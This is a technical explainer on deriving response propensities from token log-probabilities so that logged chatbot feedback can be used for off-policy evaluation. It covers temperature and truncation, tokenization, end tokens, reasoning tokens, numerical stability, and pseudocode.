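# Computing response propensities from token log-probabilities under truncated sampling

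## What a response propensity is and why logged text needs one

A response propensity is the probability that a deployed language model produces a particular response to a given context. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message. This probability matters for reusing old feedback. Suppose a company has run a chat assistant for a year and stored each response with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It now has a newer model and wants to know how users would rate it.

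Off-policy evaluation uses feedback on the old model's responses to estimate how the new model would have done. The company could instead run an A/B test, in which it shows the new model to some of its users. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives two drawbacks of such tests. A poor model harms the experience of the users who see it, and each test ties up a share of the traffic for long enough to cover cycles such as the working week, which limits how many models anyone can try.

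The old log is skewed toward responses the old model tended to write, though. Off-policy estimators correct for this by dividing by the propensity, so any error in the propensity directly affects the estimate.

### How a model arrives at a response

A language model writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model takes the context plus whatever it has written so far and computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

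$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens, each representing a possible next action by a customer-support system. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

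Then comes the draw. The software lays the four probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudo-random number. A draw of 0.50 falls in the stretch that belongs to the top token; a draw of 0.70 falls just past it and selects the runner-up. The software appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again, and the loop goes on until the model emits a special end token or the response hits a length limit. (A system can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token. This is greedy decoding, and it involves no chance at all.)

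Most services adjust the model's token probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities reach a total of $p$. This set grows when the distribution is flat (*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, 2026). Both are forms of truncated sampling, and the tokens that remain at a given step are called the kept set.

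### Policies, weights and two estimators

The vocabulary of off-policy evaluation comes from advertising, search and recommendation. A policy is a rule that gives every context $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. The logging policy $\mu$ is the one that produced the log. For a chat assistant, it consists of the model together with the temperature, truncation and serving software in use when the response was generated, because all of these affect the probabilities. The target policy $\pi$ is the one the analyst wants to evaluate. The response propensity $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the logging policy gives response $y$ in context $x$, and the importance weight of a logged response is $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$.

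Given $n$ logged responses with feedback $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the inverse propensity estimator is the average of the weighted feedback:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

A response that the target would produce twice as often as the logging policy counts double, and one that it would produce half as often counts half. To see why this gives the right answer on average, fix a context $x$ and let $r(x,y)$ be the mean feedback that response $y$ earns there. Over the randomness of the logging policy, the expected value of a single term is

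$$\sum_{y} \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the target's mean feedback in that context. Averaging over contexts gives the target's overall value, so the estimator is unbiased.

The argument requires two conditions. First, the propensities must be correct. The analyst supplies the $\mu$ in the denominator, while the $\mu$ in front is the frequency with which responses actually entered the log, and the two cancel only if they are equal. If the analyst supplies some other number $p(y \mid x)$, the expectation becomes $\sum_y \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\, \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, so each response's contribution is off by the factor $\mu/p$. Second, the logging policy's support, the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability, must cover the target policy's support, because the sum on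 the left runs only over responses that the logging policy can produce. Agarwal and colleagues state a slightly weaker condition, since a response that earns zero feedback adds nothing to the sum and can be missing without harm. Truncated sampling can break the support condition because it sets the probability of many tokens to exactly zero.

Neither condition addresses who was using the model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that when users choose among models, the traits that influence their choice can also affect how they rate the output, and raw comparisons of logged scores then mix self-selected groups. A response propensity accounts for the sampler's randomness but cannot account for this self-selection, such as programmers picking one model and students another.

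The self-normalised estimator uses the same weights but divides by their sum instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, r_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, studied the self-normalised estimator as a fix for two problems with the plain one. On a finite log, the plain estimate can fall outside the range of the feedback, and adding a constant to every rating may not change the estimate by that constant. The self-normalised estimate has neither problem because it is a weighted average of logged ratings. It is biased, but they prove that it converges to the true value as the log grows. Correct weights have an expected value of 1 (the case $r = 1$ of the derivation above), so in a large log their sum is close to $n$ and the two estimators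 nearly agree. This requires full support, even for responses that users would have rated zero. If the logging policy could never produce some of those responses, the weights average less than 1 and the self-normalised estimate is too high.

### A worked example

Take a single context with two possible responses. The logging policy produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The target policy would produce each half the time. Users approve of A 30% of the time and of B 90% of the time. A log of 1,000 responses with exactly these proportions looks like this:

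| Response | Propensity | Target probability | Weight | Times logged | Approvals | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 800 | 240 | 150 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 200 | 180 | 450 |

The plain average of the log is 420 approvals in 1,000, or 0.42. That is the old policy's approval rate, and it is far too low for the new policy because the log is mostly A. The weighted total is 600, which gives 0.60 and matches the new policy's true rate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60.

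Now let someone record B's propensity as 0.1. Its weight doubles to 5, its weighted approvals rise to 900, and the estimate is 1,050 in 1,000, or 1.05. No approval rate can exceed 1. A bigger log would not help either, since 1.05 is the value on which the estimate converges. (Small logs can produce impossible values even when every propensity is right. If five logged responses happen to include three approved Bs and no approved A, the estimate is 7.5/5 = 1.5. That kind of excess fades as data accumulates.)

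The self-normalised estimator gives 1,050/1,500 = 0.70 on the same faulty record, which is plausible but wrong by ten percentage points. The fault shows in the average weight, which is 1.5 when it should be near 1. An error in the other direction is even harder to notice. If B's propensity is recorded as 0.4, the inverse propensity estimate is 0.375, which is a possible approval rate but further from the true rate than the unweighted 0.42.

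If there were only two possible responses, counting would be enough to estimate their propensities. If B appeared 200 times in 1,000 logged responses, its propensity would be about 0.2. Counting does not work for text because there are too many possible responses. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens. Most responses longer than a few words will appear in a log only once, and a single appearance is almost no evidence of whether the response had one chance in a thousand or one in a trillion. The propensity therefore has to come from the model's token probabilities.

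### Three distributions for the same token

The trouble is that a logged token can have three different probabilities, and people mix them up.

The raw distribution is the softmax of the logits before temperature, penalties or truncation. A token's raw log-probability is the logarithm of its probability under this distribution. The sampler distribution is the one the software drew the token from, after all those adjustments, and the logarithm of the token's probability under it is the sampler log-probability. The rescored distribution comes from running the stored response through the model again later, often with different software, to obtain probabilities that nobody saved during generation.

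Only the sampler distribution gives the propensity, because $\mu$ in the unbiasedness argument stands for how often responses entered the log, and the sampler drew those responses. In the four-token example, Hydari and Iqbal show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from a raw value of 0.637 to 0.869 and lowers the least likely token's from 0.019 to 0.001. An analyst who divides by 0.637 instead of 0.869 inflates the leading token's weight by 36%, and such factors multiply across the tokens in a response.

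Rescoring also gives only an approximation of the logging model's raw distribution. Even with identical model weights and an identical prompt, the probabilities can shift slightly with the other requests in the batch, the numerical precision and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal list all three among the sources of variation in serving. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* cites 2026 work that ran three models through five inference frameworks and got different benchmark scores even under greedy decoding, where the sampler plays no part. The analyst still has to apply the original sampler settings to the rescored distribution.

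The numerator of the weight, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the target policy's probability of generating the logged response. The target policy did not generate that response, so this probability can only be computed by scoring the logged text. If the company plans to deploy the target policy with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p truncation, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability under those settings.

### Where published studies got their propensities

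This problem rarely arises outside text. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a system that picks artwork and video previews for viewers. Netflix controls the exploration policy that randomly chooses each item, so it logs the item's exact propensity when serving it and doesn't need to estimate it.

Studies of text have mostly had to work around missing propensities. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, observed that commercial translation systems usually log only the most probable translation. To test evaluation methods, they simulated a random log by sampling translations of 10,000 sentences from their own model, so the model's probability for each translation was its propensity. In place of user ratings they used BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with a human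 reference translation. Even with known propensities, the self-normalised estimator missed the target system's true score by an average of 4.00 points for transcribed talks and 7.78 for news.

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, a companion paper by Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), sets every propensity to 1 for logs without randomness and states that this leaves the logging policy's sampling bias uncorrected. In the worked example, a system without randomness would show A every time, so the log would contain no B and no choice of weights could recover B's 90% approval.

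Another option is to define the action as something coarser than the full text. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, study systems that choose a prompt for each user and pass it to a fixed language model. Their standard importance weight uses only the probability of the chosen prompt. This works because the old and new policies share the model, so the probability of the sentence given the prompt appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. It no longer cancels if the new policy uses a different model, as in the case of a company with a new assistant. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also uses coarser actions, defined by which tool the coach used and which style it adopted. Exact propensities for those choices were unavailable, so the study fitted calibrated classifiers to the log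 and multiplied their outputs.

A classifier can also estimate the whole weight. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) evaluated models on human preference data from Chatbot Arena without access to token probabilities, and trained a classifier to approximate the ratio between target and logging policy. Weighting by this estimated ratio did badly, with a mean error in the estimated win rate of 0.414 for GPT-4 and 0.272 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method, which matches responses by meaning and needs no propensities, reduced the errors to 0.049 and 0.010 in its main configuration. These results are a reason to be wary of estimated ratios, but they don't show how well exact propensities would have done on the same data.

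Estimated propensities can work better than known ones. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback*, prove that a surrogate policy fitted to the logged actions by maximum likelihood can give a smaller mean squared error than the known propensities, provided that the fitted family contains the true logging policy and some smoothness conditions hold. Their experiments used multi-label classification and ad placement. For free text, the surrogate would have to be a language model fitted to the log closely enough to reproduce the old system's probabilities, which is much harder.

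Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) computed propensities from language models in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. They took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses by popular models, and scored every response with two other models, Phi-3 and Llama 3. They treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of the two. For each prompt, they rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over the seven responses, so each propensity is the probability of picking that response from the seven. These propensities are suitable for comparing estimators, but a live log requires the probability that the model that wrote a response would produce it, out of everything it could have written.

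## Adding up token log-probabilities for one response

Because a language model draws one token at a time, the response propensity is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it drew. Write the response as tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, where $y_n$ is the end token, and let $y_{<t}$ stand for the tokens before position $t$. The chain rule of probability gives

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

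This is an identity, with no assumption that tokens are independent, because each factor conditions on everything that came before it. Each factor is a sampler probability, so it includes the effects of temperature and truncation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \mu(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks a question and the logged answer is "Yes." The two policies give its tokens these probabilities:

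| Token | Logging policy | Logarithm | Target policy | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| . | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| end token | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| Whole response | 0.27 | −1.309 | 0.06 | −2.813 |

The importance weight is 0.06/0.27, or 0.22. The logarithms give the same answer, since −2.813 minus −1.309 is −1.504, and $e^{-1.504}$ is 0.22. (Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would give an average, which is not the logarithm of the response's probability.)

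### Which tokens count

The sequence that a model extends usually contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the results of searches or calculations, and the model's own output. Only tokens that the sampler drew contribute a factor to the response's probability, and the others are part of the context.

The reason is easiest to see with a tool. Say the assistant writes a search query $a_1$, the search engine returns results $o_1$, and the assistant then writes its answer $a_2$. The probability of the whole exchange under the logging policy is

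$$\mu(a_1 \mid x)\; P(o_1 \mid a_1)\; \mu(a_2 \mid x, a_1, o_1)$$

The target policy would send the same query to the same search engine, so the middle factor is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The query's probability still counts because the model sampled the query. The search results affect the last factor, so they must be in the context when either model scores the answer. If the search engine has changed since the log was made, the middle factor no longer cancels, and the estimate describes the target policy working with the old search engine.

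Reinforcement learning systems also have to separate the tokens a model generated from the rest of the text, because they train only on the generated tokens. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, defines a mask that equals 1 for tokens the policy sampled and 0 for all others, and keeps log-probabilities only where the mask is 1. *Polar* (2026) copies the generated tokens from the serving engine's output and marks only those as trainable. The same kind of mask can be applied to a chatbot log to select which log-probabilities to add up.

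The hard cases are the tokens at the start and end of a message. A chat template turns a list of messages into one token sequence and adds markers showing who is speaking. Markers that the template inserts do not count towards the sum, and neither does any opening text that the operator wrote for the assistant. The marker with which the model ends its turn does count. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives an example from Miles, a reinforcement learning framework. Qwen3 stops after sampling an end-of-turn marker, and its template then adds a newline, so the sum includes the marker's log-probability but not the newline's.

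GLM-4.7 is harder to handle because it ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next message, either a user's or a tool's. If the next message has a different role, Miles overwrites the marker and sets its mask to zero so that the replacement doesn't affect training. The propensity calculation must include the marker the model originally sampled, because sampling it ended the response. The software therefore has to log that marker before overwriting it.

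### How the response ended

Without the end token, the product in the example, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, is the probability that a response begins with "Yes.", including longer responses that go on to explain. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, call this the prefix probability. They write the probability of a complete string as its prefix probability times the probability of ending there.

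Omitting the end token can badly distort a weight. In the example, the weight for "Yes." becomes 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, three times the correct value. The target policy tends to produce longer responses and would usually have continued after "Yes.", but in this response only the end token's probability reflects that difference.

A response that hits a length limit has no end token, because the model never drew one, so its propensity is the prefix probability. If the limit had been two tokens, the log would contain "Yes." with a propensity of 0.30. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) points out that such a response lacks its closing token, so an analyst who rebuilds the conversation with a chat template should not count a closing marker that the template adds.

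The numerator depends on the target policy's limit. If the limit is the same, the numerator is also a prefix probability, here 0.20. If the target's limit is higher, the target would produce the same text as a finished response only by drawing the end token at that point, so the numerator is 0.06. The end token's probability is usually tiny when a response stops in the middle of a sentence.

A stop string is text that makes the serving software halt generation. An operator might use "User:" to keep a model from writing the user's next line. Suppose the sampler draws "User" and then ":", and the software removes both from the text it returns. The sum should still include both tokens' log-probabilities because the sampler drew them, and there is no end token to add. An analyst who sees only the trimmed text would compute the probability of a prefix, which is too high. If the target policy will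 run without that stop string, the numerator must include an end token after the same visible text.

The log therefore has to record how each response ended. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, returns a finish reason and a separate stop reason with each response. The stop reason is the stop string or token ID that halted generation. It is empty if generation ended any other way, including when the model sampled its ordinary end token.

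### Why the log needs token IDs

The saved text of a response is not enough to recover its tokens. A vocabulary that contains "Hello" usually also contains shorter pieces such as "Hel" and "lo", and both sequences produce the same text. The tokeniser, the program that converts text to token IDs, always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical split. Sampling from a model sometimes produces a different split. In that case, converting the text back into tokens gives a sequence that the model never emitted.

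The number of possible splittings is huge. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, calculated that the vocabulary of Llama 2 allows more than $10^{267}$ splittings of their own abstract. The probability of a text $s$ is the sum over all of them:

$$\mu(s \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \mathrm{text}(y) = s} \mu(y \mid x)$$

They also proved that computing this sum is #P-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known or expected.

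Serving software can also alter the text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that the components that extract tool calls may repair invalid syntax or change spacing before returning the output. A faulty tool call can then appear in the log as a correct one, which has a different probability from the call the model wrote.

A response should be scored under the prompt that was actually sent, because the model generated the response from that prompt. LMSYS describes chat templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 that drop the assistant's earlier reasoning from the prompt once a new user message arrives, and a template that adds spaces to an earlier tool call when it writes the call out again. Joining the saved outputs of such a conversation would produce a context that the model was never given. He et al. make the same objection to training frameworks that replace part of a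 prompt with the tokens the model originally sampled.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured how splitting one context token into two changes the log-probability that OLMo-2-7B gives to a fixed continuation. Over 526 possible splits in twenty sentences, the median change was a drop of 0.11 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. The largest drop was 4.02 nats, which makes it 56 times less likely. About 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely.

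Storing the token IDs avoids these problems. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's chat interface can return the token IDs of both prompt and response if the request sets `return_token_ids` (vLLM, *No More Retokenization Drift*). Many commercial interfaces don't return token IDs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found that the services for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku returned the text and the number of tokens, but not the tokens themselves.

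### When the emitted sequence is enough

An analyst who has the token IDs does not need the sum over splittings. Treat the token sequence as the action, and suppose that the user's feedback depends only on the text. Repeating the derivation for the inverse propensity estimator gives

$$\sum_{y} \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r\big(x, \mathrm{text}(y)\big) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r\big(x, \mathrm{text}(y)\big) = \sum_{s} \pi(s \mid x)\, r(x, s)$$

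The right-hand side is the target's mean feedback, as before. Both models must use the same vocabulary so the target can score the logged token IDs, and the logging policy must give nonzero probability to every token sequence the target can produce. Weighting by token sequence adds a little noise, because responses with the same text but different tokenizations get different weights. These weights average out to the weight for the text.

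The target and logging probabilities must refer to the same token sequence. They may not if the software saved the log-probabilities at generation time but kept only the text, and the analyst converts that text back into tokens to score it under the target. Suppose the logging model drew "Hel" and "lo" with a combined probability of 0.001, but the text converts back to the single token "Hello", which has probability 0.5 under the target. The weight is then 0.5/0.001 = 500, even if the two models are identical. On average, this mistake counts each text once for every token sequence the logging policy could have drawn to produce it. In a real log, it shows up as a few enormous weights.

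If the log contains only text, the analyst can use the canonical splitting $c$ for both models. The expected contribution of text $s$ then becomes its correct contribution times

$$\frac{\pi(c \mid s, x)}{\mu(c \mid s, x)}$$

where $\pi(c \mid s, x)$ is the share of the text's probability that the target gives to the canonical splitting, and $\mu(c \mid s, x)$ is the logging policy's share. The error depends on whether the two shares differ. Two models that each put 90% on the canonical splitting cause no error at all.

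For most text, the shares appear to be close to 1. Geh and colleagues estimated the full sum for a range of strings under Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba, and never found it meaningfully larger than the canonical probability. But the share can be much lower for rare words. Geh and colleagues report that the made-up word "Hypnopaturist" had only 0.0004 of its probability on the canonical splitting and 0.9948 on another. If the target model gave the canonical splitting a share of 0.9, the error would be a factor of 2,250.

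Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for summing over all tokenizations of a text, and found that this made the largest difference on text unlike the training data. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, used GPT-2 and BLOOM to test the usual shortcut of scoring only the default tokenization. Their method cuts a text into blocks of about one word, scores up to 128 tokenizations of each block, and samples among them in proportion to the model's probabilities. It estimates the sum from 30 such samples per text. The shortcut's log-likelihood differed from this estimate by less than 0.5% in most cases, and by up to 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches.

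A gap of half a percent in log-probability can mean a large factor in probability. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.0050 bits per character. Over a response of 1,000 characters, that adds up to 5 bits, which makes the text 32 times as probable as its canonical splitting. For BLOOM on French, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.7. Much of this cancels when the target and logging models have similar gaps. The gap may also be smaller for a chatbot's own output, which probably contains fewer words that are unusual for the model than these human-written test texts do.

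Studies of generated text measure how often a model departs from the canonical splitting:

| Study | What the models wrote | Responses with a non-canonical splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Chatzi and colleagues | Short English texts and maths answers, two open models | 0.2% to 8.6% |
| Chatzi and colleagues | Translations into Turkish, the same models | 28% and 44% |
| Dong and Qin | Arithmetic and school maths, four models | up to 5.2% |

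The last row comes from *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, in which Dong and Qin (2026) converted generated text back into tokens as a reinforcement learning trainer would. This changed up to 5.2% of responses, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. Models produce non-canonical tokens much more often without a prompt. Vieira and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B imply that only about 38% of the texts it writes unprompted are canonical throughout. Geh and colleagues found that most non-canonical cases in their own samples were code or languages other than English. An English-language chatbot log is probably closer to the first row of the table than to these unprompted samples, but a Turkish log that stores only text may lose the exact tokens of a large share of its responses.

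If the target model has a different vocabulary, it cannot score the logged token IDs, so the numerator has to be its probability for the text. Dividing that by the probability of the emitted sequence would count texts several times, as in the "Hello" example. One valid solution is to give zero weight to logged responses with non-canonical splittings and divide by the emitted sequence's probability for the rest. Each text then counts once, provided the logging policy could have produced the canonical splitting of every text the target might write. The numerator is still a sum over the target's own splittings. The probability of the target's canonical splitting is a lower bound on this sum, and Chirkova and colleagues' method estimates the sum.

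### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only the answer or a summary. The same argument applies as for splittings. Call the reasoning $z$ and the answer $a$. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which nobody can compute, but the weight

$$\frac{\pi(z, a \mid x)}{\mu(z, a \mid x)}$$

is valid if the feedback depends only on the answer. The reasoning tokens go into the sum of log-probabilities like any others.

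Leaving the reasoning tokens $z$ in the context and counting only the answer $a$ gives the weight $\pi(a \mid x, z)/\mu(a \mid x, z)$. Feedback weighted this way estimates the expected feedback for a hybrid in which the old model reasons and the new model writes the answer. If the new model improves mainly in its reasoning, this estimate will miss that improvement.

The log must therefore contain the reasoning tokens that the model sampled, not a summary of them. When Chatzi and colleagues counted tokens from GPT-5 mini, they had to subtract reasoning tokens that the service reported but did not show. A customer of such a service cannot compute a response's propensity, though the provider could.

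### Underflow

Multiplying hundreds of probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store. Suppose the tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −0.5 nats, so a typical token has probability of about 0.61. A response of $n$ tokens then has probability $e^{-0.5n}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero. The probability therefore rounds to zero for any response longer than 207 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. In 64-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$, and the limit is 1,490 tokens.

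32-bit numbers start losing significant digits earlier, below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and some hardware rounds numbers this small to zero. The probability of the response in this example falls below that threshold after 174 tokens.

An importance weight can be of ordinary size even when both of its probabilities underflow to zero. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −800.0 under the logging policy and −798.6 under the target policy. Both probabilities are zero in 64-bit arithmetic, so dividing them gives 0/0. Subtracting the logging log-probability from the target log-probability gives 1.4, so the weight is $e^{1.4}$, or about 4.1.

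### Staying in logarithms

The solution is to work with logarithms from the logits onward and exponentiate only at the end. For a token with logit $z_i$, the log-probability is

$$\log p_i = z_i - m - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j - m), \qquad m = \max_j z_j$$

This function is the log-softmax. Subtracting $m$ from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{-m}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax. The subtraction prevents overflow, which a logit of 89 would otherwise cause in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest exponential becomes exactly 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the vocabulary size. Some terms may underflow to zero, but they are too small to affect the sum.

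The four logits in Hydari and Iqbal's toy example are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Subtracting the maximum, 2.5, gives shifted logits of 0, −1.15, −1.5 and −3.5, and their exponentials add up to 1.570. The logarithm of that sum is 0.451, and subtracting it from each shifted logit gives log-probabilities of −0.451, −1.601, −1.951 and −3.951. The first corresponds to a probability of 0.637, as before. Computing the softmax first and then taking its logarithm is less safe, because the probability of a very unlikely token can round to zero, which has a logarithm of minus infinity.

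Summing the token log-probabilities requires at least 32-bit precision. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. At 128 and above, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are at least 1 apart. If every token contributes −0.5, the running total reaches −128 after 256 tokens and then stops changing, because each new result rounds back to −128. A 32-bit total is accurate enough for responses of ordinary length. After 100,000 such tokens, however, the total would be near −50,000, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.004 apart, and the accumulated rounding error could reach a few tenths of a nat. Summing in 64-bit precision removes that error and takes little extra compute, but it does not remove errors already in the logits from low-precision arithmetic inside the model.

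The analyst then subtracts the logging policy's total from the target policy's to get the log-weight $\ell_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \mu(y_i \mid x_i)$, and exponentiates it to get the weight.

The self-normalised estimator allows one more safeguard. Its value stays the same if every weight is multiplied by the same constant, so the analyst can subtract the largest log-weight $M$ from all of them:

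$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i \exp(\ell_i - M)\, r_i}{\sum_i \exp(\ell_i - M)}, \qquad M = \max_i \ell_i$$

With log-weights of −760, −761 and −765, every weight underflows to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic. After the shift, which subtracts the largest log-weight from each, the weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.0067. If users approved of the first and third responses, the estimate is 1.0067/1.3746, or 0.73. The shift doesn't make this estimate trustworthy, though. Correct weights average 1, so log-weights this far below zero probably mean that the propensities are wrong or that the two policies hardly overlap.

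### What can still go wrong

The inverse propensity estimator has no denominator to cancel a constant added to every log-weight. A weight overflows if its logarithm exceeds about 88.7 in 32-bit arithmetic or 709.8 in 64-bit. An analyst can avoid the overflow by reporting the logarithm of the estimate, but an approval rate of $e^{700}$ is still meaningless.

Infinite values need separate treatment. If the target policy cannot produce a token, the token's log-probability under that policy is minus infinity and the response's weight is correctly zero. If the logging policy's log-probability is minus infinity, the record must be faulty, because that policy produced the response. The weight would be infinite, or undefined if the target's log-probability is also minus infinity. When every weight in a log is zero, $M$ is minus infinity and the self-normalised estimate does not exist.

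Programmers often avoid infinities by clipping (replacing any log-probability below some floor with the floor itself), but this distorts the weight. Suppose the floor is −10 and the logged response contains a token that the target policy can never produce, so the response's true weight is zero. If the logging policy gave that token a log-probability of −4, the token contributes a factor of $e^{-6}$ after clipping. If the remaining tokens have a combined log-ratio of +7, the response gets a weight of $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, and counts more than an average response.

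Clipping also distorts the denominator of the importance weight. With a floor of −10, a token that the logging policy drew with a log-probability of −12 is recorded as −10, which makes the propensity 7.4 times too high and the weight too low by the same factor. Adding a small constant to a probability before taking its logarithm has a similar effect.

### Pseudocode

When rescoring a response, it is easy to read each token's score from the wrong row of logits. The logits at position $j$ predict the token at position $j+1$, so the first response token's score is in the row for the last prompt token. A script posted in *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, handles this by subtracting one from the position of each response token. Without that correction, the code computes the probability that each token is followed by a copy of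 itself.

The function below computes the log-probability of one logged response. The `adjust` step stands for the policy's temperature, penalties and truncation.

```
function log_prob(model, settings, ids, drawn):
    # ids:   exact token IDs of prompt, response and tool output
    # drawn: true where the logging policy's sampler drew the token
    rows = model.logits(ids)          # rows[j] predicts ids[j + 1]
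    total = 0.0                       # 64-bit
    for each position j where drawn[j] is true:
        z = adjust(to_float32(rows[j - 1]), settings)
        m = max(z)
        total += z[ids[j]] - m - log(sum(exp(z - m)))
    return total
```

If the software rewrote the context between two model calls, for example by removing earlier reasoning, the analyst needs separate `ids` for each call and adds the totals. For the logging policy, saved sampler log-probabilities can replace the whole function. The code assumes that both policies end a response the same way. If their length limits or stop strings differ, the numerator may need an extra end token.

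The self-normalised estimate for a log of $n$ responses is then:

```
for i = 1 to n:
    if log_mu[i] is not finite: stop and report a faulty record
    log_w[i] = log_pi[i] - log_mu[i]

M = max(log_w)
if M is minus infinity: stop, no response has positive weight
v = exp(log_w - M)
estimate = sum(v * feedback) / sum(v)
```

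## Recomputing the distribution after temperature, top-k and top-p

The `adjust` step in the pseudocode above turns the model's logits into the distribution from which the serving software draws a token. Take a single step. Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ after any penalties, biases and masks, let $T$ be the temperature, and let $S$ be the kept set. The sampler probability of token $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(z_j/T)} \quad \text{if } i \in S, \qquad q_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

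The sum includes only the kept tokens. In code, setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity and then applying the log-softmax gives $\log q_i$ without underflow.

An analyst who has probabilities instead of logits can use an equivalent formula. A token's raw log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and that constant cancels. If $p_i$ is the raw probability and there are no penalties or biases, then

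$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, and a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each. At temperature 1, rescaling divides each kept token's probability by the kept mass $Z$, the total probability of the kept set, so $q_i = p_i / Z$.

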